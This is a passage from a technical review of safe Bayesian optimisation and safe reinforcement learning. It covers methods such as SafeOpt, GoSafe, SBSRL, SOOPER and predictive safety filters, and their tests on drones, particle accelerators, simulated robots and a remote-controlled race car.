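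The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller, again with two settings, and measured performance by the drone's distance from its target position. When the only limit was on performance, the algorithm moved towards more aggressive settings because they reduced this distance. These settings also amplified sensor noise, and Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

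A low tracking error does not mean that a flight is safe, so a better Gaussian process would not have solved this problem. The researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate, since rapid rotation indicates that it is oscillating around its target. With both limits, the algorithm found better settings by increasing the damping, and it stopped expanding the safe set before breaking either limit. The rotation limit left little margin, because the manoeuvre is hard to perform below 0.4 radians per second.

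The algorithm then tuned the same controller for flying in a circle at 1 metre per second, without breaking the limits on rotation and tracking error. Berkenkamp and colleagues next added speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process, so that flights at one speed informed predictions at nearby speeds. At each step, they chose the highest speed for which the model had identified a safe setting. They reached 1.8 metres per second, above which the drone could no longer stay close enough to the circle.

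### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt searches outward from its starting point, so it cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. If gentle and firm steering are both safe, but anything in between makes the car swerve, a search that starts with gentle steering will never try firm steering.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get across such gaps by intervening during a run. Their algorithm has three stages:

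1. Run SafeOpt from the machine's usual starting state until it has little left to learn there.
2. Start from other states and learn where known settings can still keep the machine safe. These settings become fallback policies for those states.
3. Try settings outside the safe set while monitoring the machine. If its state gets close to the edge of the region where a fallback policy is known to work, switch to that policy. If the run finishes without a switch, add the new setting to the safe set and return to the first stage.

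Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm. The algorithm tuned two gains of the controller that balanced the pole, and the pole never fell during the tuning. The first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. In the third, the fallback policy ended most trials early, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller.

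For comparison, they ran a constrained Bayesian optimiser that discourages unsafe trials but does not forbid them. It found a similarly good controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. However, they set its length scale for the gains to ten times GoSafe's to speed up exploration, which may partly explain the failures.

GoSafe works only if danger develops slowly enough for the fallback policy to take over, so it would not help with a setting that breaks a component immediately. On the pendulum, the extra safety also required more than 100 additional trials for a small improvement.

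### Particle accelerators with many settings

SafeOpt checks every combination of settings on a grid. With 100 possible values per setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and 16 give $10^{32}$. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) call SafeOpt difficult to apply with more than three settings.

Their alternative, LineBO, searches along one straight line at a time. Each line passes through the best setting found so far, and its direction may be random, follow a single parameter or follow the estimated direction of steepest improvement. A variant, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt to search each line. SafeLineBO can miss settings that SafeOpt would reach. If the safe set is U-shaped, for example, a straight line from one arm to the other crosses unsafe settings.

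Kirschner and colleagues tried both versions on SwissFEL, an X-ray laser driven by an electron accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They deliberately mistuned the machine and made two runs each of LineBO and Nelder-Mead, a standard search method with no probabilistic model. LineBO improved the pulse energy faster and reached a higher final value. In a separate comparison, SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above a set minimum, which protects the laser's users from interruptions rather than the machine from damage. These runs did not test the more serious limit, on stray electrons, because the monitors that detect them were unavailable.

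The institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) provided a harder test. Its protection system stops the beam if any of a large number of temperature, current and radiation-loss signals exceeds its limit, and restarting takes time. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, adjusted the currents of focusing magnets to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals, while watching 224 signals that could stop the beam. They rescaled each signal $s_i$ by its limit $s_{i,\max}$:

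$$g_i(a)=\frac{s_i(a)-s_{i,\max}}{s_{i,\max}}\le 0.$$

Safe values are negative here, so the upper bound is the pessimistic one. For signals with a warning level below their shutdown level, the limit was the warning level.

The method first tests settings near the current best to find a promising direction, then searches along that line. The main version limits each step to 10% of the allowed range because the accelerator's feedback systems need time to adjust after a large change. The researchers compared the method with Nelder-Mead, Bayesian optimisation without safety constraints, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples settings around its current best guess.

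| Method | Low beam intensity, 5 magnets | Full beam intensity, 16 magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | No beam stops | Main version finished twice without a beam stop; another version stopped the beam after 110 steps |
| Bayesian optimisation without constraints | Stopped the beam at step 19 | – |
| CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit at step 12 without stopping the beam | Stopped the beam after 50 steps |
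| Nelder-Mead | Exceeded limits at steps 2–4, stopped the beam at step 12 | – |

At low intensity, the safe methods and CMA-ES all reduced losses to about the same low level, and the main safe version got there fastest. At full intensity, the machine was already close to its best settings, so there was less to gain. Overall, the main safe version did at least as well as CMA-ES, and its losses were no higher than those human operators achieved. Without a step limit, the low-intensity search took about 1.5 times as long, mostly because the machine needed longer to settle.

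The results favour the safe methods, but three runs of these methods at full intensity, one of which stopped the beam, are too few to estimate a failure rate. Those runs also used an earlier set-up, which combined the 224 signals into a single constraint, the largest of the rescaled values, instead of modelling each signal separately. It left no margin below the limit, whereas the low-intensity runs used a margin of 10%. A maximum can change slope abruptly when a different signal becomes the largest, and a smooth Gaussian process fits such changes badly. Kirschner and colleagues suggest this poor fit as one explanation for the beam stop, and measurement noise close to a limit as another.

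The confidence bounds were also narrow, at one standard deviation on each side. In the worked example above, bounds that narrow would have raised the lower bound for the setting with similarity 0.80 from −0.42 to 0.19, so the setting would have been allowed. The good record at HIPA therefore depended on the step limit and the margin as well as on the model's uncertainty.

The 2022 trials on SwissFEL compared CMA-ES with the safe method, run both with and without the step limit. Signals from 16 loss monitors were combined into one constraint. All three methods reached a similar pulse energy, and the version with the step limit kept the energy steadier during tuning. No electron losses occurred, so these runs show little about how well the constraint works.

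### When the length scale is too long

Kirschner and colleagues show in simulation how the model can fail. They keep the objective and constraint the same and try length scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of the allowed range. With the shorter two, the safe set grows gradually as measurements come in. With 0.5, the model classifies too wide an interval as safe after the first measurement, and the algorithm then tries a setting that breaks the limit.

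In the worked example, one good measurement lets the method treat settings up to 0.46 length scales away as safe. That is less than 5% of the range in each direction if the length scale is 0.1, but 23% if it is 0.5.

An unsafe trial can also leave the algorithm stuck, because once the model classifies the current setting as unsafe, there may be no safe setting within one permitted step. Kirschner and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier safe setting and restarting, preferably with a shorter length scale.

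At the Paul Scherrer Institute, operators could check the model while it ran. For each line, the software plotted the measurements, the predictions and their confidence bands, and marked the settings predicted to be safe. An expert could inspect this plot after the first measurement and shorten the length scale or narrow the allowed range if the safe interval looked too wide. During the search, more caution was needed if the curve was much smoother than the data or if trials came close to a limit. A safe set that barely grew suggested that the length scale was too short.

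This check uses knowledge the Gaussian process lacks, but it makes safety depend partly on the operator's judgement. Each plot shows only one line through a space of up to 16 dimensions. The operator may also share a mistaken assumption built into the model, for example if nobody knows that losses rise sharply beyond a certain magnet current.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also warns that safety depends heavily on choices such as the length scale, and cites a 2019 report of safety violations caused by poor choices.

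### Recent use in accelerators and industry

Learned safe sets have also been used outside the Paul Scherrer Institute. The review *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) cites a safe algorithm for the system that synchronises the European XFEL, another X-ray laser. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes a 2024 application to a car's steering controller, which relies on an assumed limit on how fast the safety value can change between settings.

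Several newer projects rely on simpler protection. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a tool for SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan that continually injects new particles into its storage rings. The tool adjusts three settings to increase the share of injected particles that stay in the ring. It searches a small region around the current settings, sized according to operators' experience, and then moves the region to the best setting found. It also splits each change into small steps. Safety comes from these small regions and steps, while the Gaussian process helps find better settings.

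They used the tool on 12 days in November and December 2024, while the collider was taking data. On six of those days, injection efficiency improved by more than normal fluctuations could plausibly explain. On 25 December, one of the six, it rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed a record beam current in one of the rings. The tool never triggered an emergency beam stop, but 12 days is a short record. Even if the chance of a beam stop were 22% per day, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

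Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, used Bayesian optimisation only to steer the beam at the Canadian laboratory TRIUMF, while a simulation of the accelerator set the focusing. Limits on each device and on its rate of change restricted the search, and an automatic cut-off responded to beam losses. In three experiments, this reduced the number of trials by a factor of four to six compared with optimising focusing and steering together.

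*Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tunes an industrial motor drive's current controller directly on the hardware, with results competitive with expert tuning. It aims to minimise overshoot and oscillation, but this does not by itself rule out a bad trial in advance.

The most recent accelerator tests also dealt with a machine that changes over time. Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, tuned seven settings of a proton and ion accelerator at Los Alamos. They began with a Gaussian process trained on simulations, past operating data or both. For the first 50 steps, they used Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the posterior and moves to its best point. This does not avoid uncertain settings, so they protected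 the machine with fixed limits on each step and on the total range. The program then switched to extremum seeking, which reduces the losses by making small oscillating changes to the settings, without a model.

All six runs ended with losses at about 70–80% of their initial level. Every run used both methods, so the improvement is not due to Bayesian optimisation alone. The runs differed more in the early, Bayesian phase. Losses peaked at 5–6% above their initial level when the model used simulations alone or included only the past week's operating data, and at 13–23% above it when the model included one or three months of data. Leon and colleagues had time for only one run per data set, but they conclude that the accelerator drifts enough to make data older than a week less useful.

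Drift is a problem for SafeOpt too, because its Gaussian process gives old measurements as much weight as new ones. A setting that was safe last month stays in the safe set even if the machine has changed. Leon and colleagues suggest giving older data less weight or leaving them out. In a safe search, this would widen the confidence bounds around old measurements and shrink the safe set until new trials confirmed that those settings were still safe.

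## How is a whole policy kept cautious while it learns?

SafeOpt evaluates a policy by comparing its two or three settings with settings it has already tried. This does not work for a neural network policy, which may have tens of thousands of adjustable weights. For such policies, researchers usually estimate uncertainty about the machine's dynamics instead. They fit a Gaussian process or an ensemble to the dynamics, simulate each policy in that model, and allow for how wrong the model could be.

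Ideally, they would accept a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit $d$ in every model that the data leave plausible:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le d.$$

Here $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if the car follows the dynamics $f$. The set $\mathcal F_n$ contains every $f$ that stays within a chosen number of standard deviations of the model's mean prediction after $n$ episodes of driving. Finding the worst $f$ in this set is generally intractable, so practical methods replace the search with something that takes less computation.

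### Adding uncertainty to the cost

The simplest replacement is a penalty. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, simulate the car using only the mean prediction, but add a multiple of the model's standard deviation $\sigma_n$ to the cost of each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count less. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raises the cost of a route through unfamiliar ground, even if the model predicts no collision there. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can minimise the penalised cost as they would any other cost.

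Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the mean model predicts a cost of 4 for each of two routes. The standard deviations add up to 1 along the familiar route and 8 along the unfamiliar one. With $\lambda=1$, the penalised costs are 5 and 12, so only the familiar route is within the limit. With $\lambda=0.5$, they are 4.5 and 8, so both routes are within it.

Wendl and colleagues derive a weight, $\lambda$, that makes the penalised cost an upper bound on the true worst case, but this weight can be very large. For a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, seven state coordinates, bounds of two standard deviations and a noise level of 0.1, their formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 7 to the cost of a step, when the true cost is at most 1. Vignola and colleagues object that such tightening often makes policies too conservative.

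A penalty also applies equally to dangerous and harmless uncertainty. If the model cannot predict the car's exact speed on an empty stretch of asphalt, the penalty lowers the route's score even though there is nothing to hit.

### Concentrating caution where errors are costly

Some methods train a safety critic instead of modelling the dynamics. This network predicts the future cost of an action directly from recorded experience. A conservative safety critic is trained to overestimate this cost. According to *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), it tends to overestimate across large regions, which blurs the boundary between dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones. Training improves the policy by following the slope of the predicted cost, which is close to zero if nearly every action looks equally dangerous.

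Their Uncertain Safety Critic applies most of the overestimation where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each recorded state and action, it computes the score

$$u=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ measures how the prediction changes with each of the critic's weights, the $g_i$ are the same quantities for the samples in the current training batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant. This has the same form as the predictive variance in Bayesian linear regression. The score is high when the batch contains little information about the weights that matter for this prediction. It is only a rough approximation to a posterior variance, because it uses one batch instead of all the data.

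The weight on the conservative term is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A familiar action with $u=0.1$ and a below-average predicted cost gets a weight of about 0.1, and an unfamiliar action with $u=3$ and an above-average predicted cost gets about 2.8.

Bethell and colleagues compared this critic with a conservative one and with DDPG, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism. In four of the six tasks, a simulated car had to reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards. The other two used a robot arm and a running robot with a speed limit. The table gives averages over training, from five runs per method.

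| Task (cost limit) | Cost, DDPG | Cost, conservative critic | Cost, Uncertain Safety Critic | Reward, conservative critic | Reward, Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 6.56 | 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.01 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
| FetchReach (5) | 8.19 | 3.91 | 3.20 | −1.53 | 3.92 |
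| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 4.13 | 3.76 |

The paper's main figure, about 40% fewer violations, matches the comparison with DDPG on CarButton1. On the button tasks, the new critic's clearer gain over the conservative critic is in reward. The new critic's average cost still exceeds the limit in four of the six tasks. In ten test runs after training on CarGoal2, its cost averaged 20.2, compared with 27.0 for the conservative critic and a limit of 5.

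The method also has a refinement step, which sets training targets for the most uncertain samples by averaging the costs of their nearest neighbours. This lowered the average cost during training on the car tasks. However, averaging adds no evidence about the places between those neighbours. If a tyre stands between two clear stretches of track, the step would train the critic to predict that the tyre's position is clear too.

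An ordinary safety critic, without deliberate overestimation, failed in the opposite way on CarButton2. Its policy had zero cost in test runs because it achieved almost nothing, with an average reward of 0.11, compared with 8.51 for the Uncertain Safety Critic.

### Why pessimism alone can freeze learning

Even a well-aimed penalty does not make a policy gather data about the options it avoids. A car that always takes the detour learns nothing about the gap between the tyres, so its pessimistic estimate of the gap's cost never falls and it never tries the gap.

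Without a safety limit, an optimistic algorithm would drive through the gap because that might be the best route. A safety limit restricts it to policies that pass the pessimistic test, which may exclude the best policy. Wendl and colleagues point out that the learner must then deliberately expand the set of policies that pass, by gathering data even where it expects little reward.

Suppose the detour earns 1 point and a slow drive near the gap earns 0.8, and both meet the safety test. The fast route through the gap would earn 3 but fails the test until the car has data from nearby. The model's uncertainty is 0.1 along the detour and 0.6 along the slow drive. A policy that maximises reward will always take the detour.

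ActSafe, a 2025 algorithm that Vignola and colleagues use as a baseline, ignores reward for the first few episodes and collects as much information as it safely can. It would choose the slow pass immediately, but may perform badly until this phase ends.

Wendl and colleagues instead add a multiple of the standard deviation to the reward. Uncertainty then counts against an action in the safety test but in its favour in the choice among safe policies. The bonus added to the reward shrinks as data come in. In the example, the car chooses the slow pass if the multiplier is above 0.4. If it is only 0.3, the car never leaves the detour, even after the detour's uncertainty has fallen to zero.

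Vignola and colleagues replace this bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each run must encounter. With a minimum of 0.5, only the slow pass qualifies. With a minimum of 0.05, the car stays on the detour until learning brings the uncertainty there below 0.05, and then it has to go elsewhere. A low minimum therefore only delays exploration. Neither route reaches a minimum of 0.7, so the algorithm drops the requirement and the car returns to the detour.

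### Requiring every sampled model to agree

The minimum is part of Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), which checks a limited number of sampled models instead of searching for the worst one. One version uses a Gaussian process.

1. Before the car drives, draw $M$ functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from the prior. Each is a complete candidate for the car's dynamics.
2. After each episode, update the Gaussian process and clip every sampled function to the new confidence bounds.
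3. Find the policy with the highest reward in the mean model, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must satisfy $J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta$ in every sampled model, and its expected total uncertainty must reach the minimum.
4. Drive one episode with this policy, add the data and repeat from step 2. If no safe policy can reach the minimum, drop that condition and keep the policy with the highest reward.

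The margin $\Delta$ allows for the fact that none of the samples matches the real car exactly.

Unlike a penalty, this check responds only to uncertainty that affects the cost. Suppose five sampled models predict costs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for a route. With a limit of 10 and a margin of 1, the route passes. If they predict 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, the average is still 4, but the route fails because one plausible model predicts that the car would hit the tyres.

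As data accumulate, clipping makes the sampled models more alike, and policies that failed in one extreme model begin to pass. But the set of safe policies can grow only step by step, so SBSRL, like SafeOpt, may never reach a good policy if every path to it leads through unsafe ones.

Vignola and colleagues tested this version on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its speed and swinging up a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. With 30 samples, SBSRL stayed within the limits in every episode across five runs of each task and reached near-optimal returns. A variant that checked the limit only in the mean model broke it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did when given three or five episodes of pure exploration.

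In these main experiments, the program took a shortcut by drawing the outcome of each step independently instead of following one sampled function through a whole run, much as in the version of trajectory sampling that switches networks. In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues followed the functions from step 1 through whole runs and again saw no violations. When they drew new functions from the posterior after every episode, the pole-on-cart task exceeded its limit of 1.5 by an average of 0.025. The reported spread is consistent with only one of the five runs exceeding the limit, by about 0.13.

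For larger problems, SBSRL replaces the sampled functions with an ensemble of five neural networks and uses a cost critic that makes a separate prediction for each network. On five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, it stayed within the limits throughout training. Each task had 25 runs, starting from five different models trained on records. MBPO, a similar algorithm without pessimism, exceeded the limit on some tasks. SBSRL also earned more reward than SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues. Four of the seven researchers who developed SBSRL also worked on SOOPER, so they probably ran it competently.

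Five samples are few for a worst-case check. If 10% of plausible models contain a particular danger, five independent draws will all miss it 59% of the time, and 30 draws will all miss it 4% of the time. In tests on the cart task, five networks were still enough to stay within the limit. Larger ensembles stayed further below it but performed slightly worse.

### Handing over to a conservative policy

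SBSRL rejects a risky policy before it drives. SOOPER lets the policy drive but can interrupt it. The algorithm needs a fallback policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator or from records, even if it is slow. At each step, it computes

$$\Phi=\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q_c$ is a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the car takes the proposed action once and then follows the fallback policy. The forecast includes the uncertainty penalty described above. If $\Phi$ is below the budget $d$, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

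The following example has a budget of 10 and no discounting.

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Sum | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Learned |
| Beside the first tyre | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Learned |
| Entering the gap | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | Fallback |
| Entering the gap, after more episodes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Learned |

Without the penalty, the sum at the gap would have been only 5, and the car would have driven on. The handover comes early enough because the algorithm had established at its previous check, beside the first tyre, that the car could take one more action and then finish under the fallback policy at an expected total cost of at most 8.

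Each handover reduces performance, because the car then earns only what the conservative route offers. SOOPER includes this loss in training by ending every simulated run where the fallback policy would take over and giving the learned policy a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would still earn. If that estimate is 1 point and another approach to the goal earns 1.5 without a handover, training favours the other approach. SAILR, an earlier algorithm, also ends runs at such points, but its designers have to choose the final reward by hand.

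The exploration bonus steers the car towards places where more data would shrink the penalty. In the table, the penalty at the gap falls from 6 to 3, after which the learned policy can continue. SOOPER can therefore improve its performance while it enlarges the safe set, without needing ActSafe's separate exploration phase.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using fallback policies trained with altered dynamics. They compared it with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual algorithm. All methods started from the same fallback policy, and each ran five times. SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task and performed at least about as well as any other method that stayed within it. In another test, it kept to the limit while learning to swing up a pole from small greyscale camera images.

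As with SBSRL, "safe" refers only to the expected cost, which Wendl and colleagues usually estimated by averaging 128 runs. The method also depends on the fallback policy keeping the system safe from wherever it takes over. For example, a policy that drives safely from the starting line may not be able to save a car already sliding towards a tyre.

### Filters that plan a way out

A safety filter changes one action at a time, and as little as possible. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a version that computes a short backup plan before each action. The plan must end in a terminal set, a group of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. For example, a car might be allowed to accelerate towards a gap only if it could still stop before reaching it.

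Such filters usually rely on engineering equations or Gaussian processes. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, designed one for neural ensembles, called UPSi. At every step, it searches for a sequence of actions that meets four conditions:

1. The first action is as close as possible to the one that the learned policy proposes.
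2. The predicted path, together with a surrounding tube that allows for random noise, stays within the safety limits.
3. The model is sufficiently certain at every step of the plan.
4. The tube ends inside the terminal set.

The controller carries out only the first action and then plans again.

UPSi measures certainty with $K$, a quantity from Infoprop that gives the share of predicted variance that comes from real noise rather than disagreement among the networks. In two of the three test tasks, the average $K$ over all state coordinates had to be at least 0.9. With that threshold, a plan in the earlier clearance example could cross the familiar stretch ($K=0.93$) but not the unfamiliar one ($K=0.04$), however much clearance the model predicted there.

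The tube itself leaves out the disagreement, on the assumption that the model's systematic error is negligible wherever $K$ is high. That assumption can fail over several steps. At $K=0.9$, the disagreement has a standard deviation one third that of the noise. If it reflects the same error at every step, and the errors add up, the car could be off course by 3.3 noise standard deviations after ten steps, which is about the same as the standard deviation that random noise alone would produce (3.2).

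UPSi widens its terminal set as it learns. If the filter finds a valid plan from a state, the system can safely reach the old terminal set from there, so UPSi can add that state to the set. After removing outliers, UPSi approximates the enlarged set with a simple shape around the collected states. The shape may include unchecked states, and Frauenknecht and colleagues recommend verifying by hand that it is conservative enough.

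In the first test of the tubes, a simulated cart with a pole stayed inside the predicted tube in 100,000 runs. For this test, the method was given constants that engineers often do not know, such as how sharply the dynamics can change. The version used for reinforcement learning replaces these constants with simpler approximations and loses the formal guarantee.

They ran this simpler version eight times on each of three simulated tasks, with a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone. Its returns matched those of unfiltered learning. It broke the limits less often than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter without a certainty condition, especially on the cart and the drone. On the drone, however, the tube covered only 40% of the predicted distribution, a value the researchers chose by testing different settings. They name the slow search for plans as a main limitation, and it hinders use on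 hardware.

Sometimes the filter finds no valid plan. It then follows the last valid plan it found, and when that plan ends, it lets the learned policy's action through unchanged.

### Filters that learn what to block

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to act as the filter, so the controller does not have to search for a plan while it drives. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, uses an ensemble of seven networks as its model. In each state, the filter network outputs a vector $u$, which splits the possible actions into an allowed and a forbidden part. An action $a$ is allowed if

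$$w^\top a\ge b,\qquad w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert_2},\qquad b=(2\lVert u\rVert_2-1)\,\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The direction of $u$ determines which actions are allowed, and its length, between 0 and 1, determines how strict the filter is. For example, a car might have a single control that runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full power). With $u=-0.25$, the filter allows everything up to half power. With $u=-0.6$, it allows only braking at a strength of 0.2 or more. If the policy then outputs half power, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed action, braking at 0.2.

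The filter network trains entirely inside the learned model, on Infoprop trajectories. It earns 1 point for each step in which the car is safe and the model's uncertainty is low. If the car fails or enters a region where the model's uncertainty is high, the network loses 100 points and the run ends. A further term penalises long vectors $u$, so that the filter blocks no more than it needs to. When Eisele and colleagues removed this term, returns fell.

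The control policy then learns with the filter on, both in the model and on the real system, and loses reward whenever the filter changes its action. The new data improve the model and enlarge the region where it is certain. The filter retrains from scratch in this larger region and becomes less strict.

Eisele and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged robot with 17 state coordinates and six controls had to walk without jumping too high or tipping over.

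| | Cart with pole | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | At most one per run | At least 100 times fewer than the other methods |
| Return compared with other safe methods | Highest | Level with PPO-Lagrangian |
| Return compared with Infoprop without a filter | Lower | Lower |
| Initial data | 30,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps |

The two safe baselines are PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits expected cost, and DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting with a simulator. On the cart, too, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods.

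This comparison leaves out failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. The comparison is fair because the baselines received the same number of uncounted steps, but a real machine would have to survive this phase. At 60 steps per second, four million steps would take 18.5 hours. The data can come from existing logs, but the logs must cover many different actions. Eisele and colleagues got this variety by replacing every second action with a random one, which few operators would allow on a real walking robot.

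They also checked the cart model's accuracy in two slices through the state space over five rounds of training. The prediction error stayed below 0.01 throughout the region counted as certain. The accurate region was considerably larger than the certain one, so the filter blocked some actions unnecessarily.

Dyna-SAuR has no exploration bonus. Its certain region grows only because the policy's random variations take the system slightly outside it. This was enough on the cart, even though the initial data lay far from the goal. On the walker, the return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet expand the certain region efficiently in systems with many dimensions, and they suggest adding active exploration.

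### Learning from records alone

If the car is not allowed to drive during training, the policy has to come from existing records. It cannot explore, so uncertainty is only a reason for caution. A common approach penalises actions that the records do not cover. Wendl and colleagues applied one such method, MOPO, to two million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task and combined it with a limit on expected cost. The resulting policy met the limit and still earned a reasonable reward.

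SBSRL can use the same program with or without new data. To train on records alone, Vignola and colleagues set the minimum uncertainty to zero and still require every model to predict an acceptable cost. They note that replacing the minimum with a maximum would keep the policy closer to the records, but they did not need this in their experiments.

Engineers can also prepare several candidate policies and choose among them by their risk under the posterior. They draw many possible systems from the posterior and simulate every candidate in each one. With 100 draws, the results for the car might look like this.

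| Candidate | Average return | Return exceeded in 95% of systems | Systems in which the cost limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast line | 2.2 | −1.5 | 12 |
| Slow pass | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Detour | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Choosing the option with the highest average selects the fast line. The percentile rule of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues selects the detour, and so does a rule that takes the best average among candidates with at most a 5% risk of breaking the limit. The slow pass also keeps that risk within 5%, but its only advantage is the information it would provide, which is useless if the car cannot learn from it.

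Comparing a few candidate policies also leaves less room for model exploitation than searching through all possible policies. In the earlier example, the model's score for the top-scoring of 100 equally good routes was about 2.5 points too high. With three routes, it would be 0.85 points too high. This advantage disappears if engineers have already optimised each candidate in the same flawed model.

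More draws make the estimated risks more precise. Three failures in 100 draws are compatible with a true share from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the slow pass might not meet the 5% limit. Extra draws require only more computing time, but they cannot correct a wrong posterior.

A policy that is too cautious stays that way without new data. Wendl and colleagues therefore used the policy they had learned from the two million records as SOOPER's fallback, and let SOOPER continue learning in the simulated task. It performed substantially better than the fallback, stayed within the cost limit and outperformed the other methods, which had started from the same policy.

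## Have uncertainty-aware policies kept real robots safe?

The most detailed evidence from real hardware comes from a remote-controlled race car, which researchers at ETH Zurich and their partners used in three studies. In the two studies where the car learned while driving, it had to reach a goal behind a group of tyres without hitting them. An external motion-capture system tracked its position and heading, and the controller sent steering and throttle commands 60 times a second. Delays in the measurements and in the car's response made the task harder because the car had moved by the time a command took effect.

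### Learning to drive among real tyres

Wendl and colleagues used the car to test SOOPER, which hands control to a conservative fallback policy when the predicted cost gets too high. They obtained the fallback policy from a simulator based on the car's equations of motion, then let SOOPER learn on the real car. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. By the end of learning, the car earned about twice as much reward as it did under the fallback policy, and the cost stayed within the limit throughout.

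In a second experiment, the researchers trained the fallback policy on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving. SOOPER again improved on it over five repetitions and stayed within the limit. Both experiments compared SOOPER with a policy designed to be cautious, which is easier to beat than a controller tuned for speed.

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL, which requires a policy to meet the cost limit in every one of several plausible models, on the same task. They recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and trained five neural networks on this data. The algorithm then learned on the car for 75 episodes, one with each new policy. Over three repetitions, it earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit of 15.

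To cope with the delays, the networks also received a short history of measurements and commands, which brought the total to 45 inputs. Vignola and colleagues chose an ensemble because a Gaussian process would work poorly with that many inputs. They describe this version as a heuristic that their safety theorems do not cover.

The car could stay within the limit and still touch a tyre, because Vignola and colleagues set the limit at 15 specifically to allow light contact. The cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed adds four times as much.

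Both papers also report the mean cost over the repetitions, with its standard error, instead of the cost of each drive. If three drives cost 0, 0 and 22, the mean and the standard error are both 7.3. Even their sum would be below 15, although one drive was well over, which a limit on expected cost allows.

To test what the check across models contributes, Vignola and colleagues also ran a version of SBSRL that applied the limit only to the average of the five predictions, starting from the same model and records. This version had higher costs during training. The test isolates the effect of pessimism on a real machine, but three repetitions are too few to say how much higher the costs would usually be. Wendl and colleagues varied SOOPER's uncertainty penalty only in simulation.

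### Policies trained only in simulation

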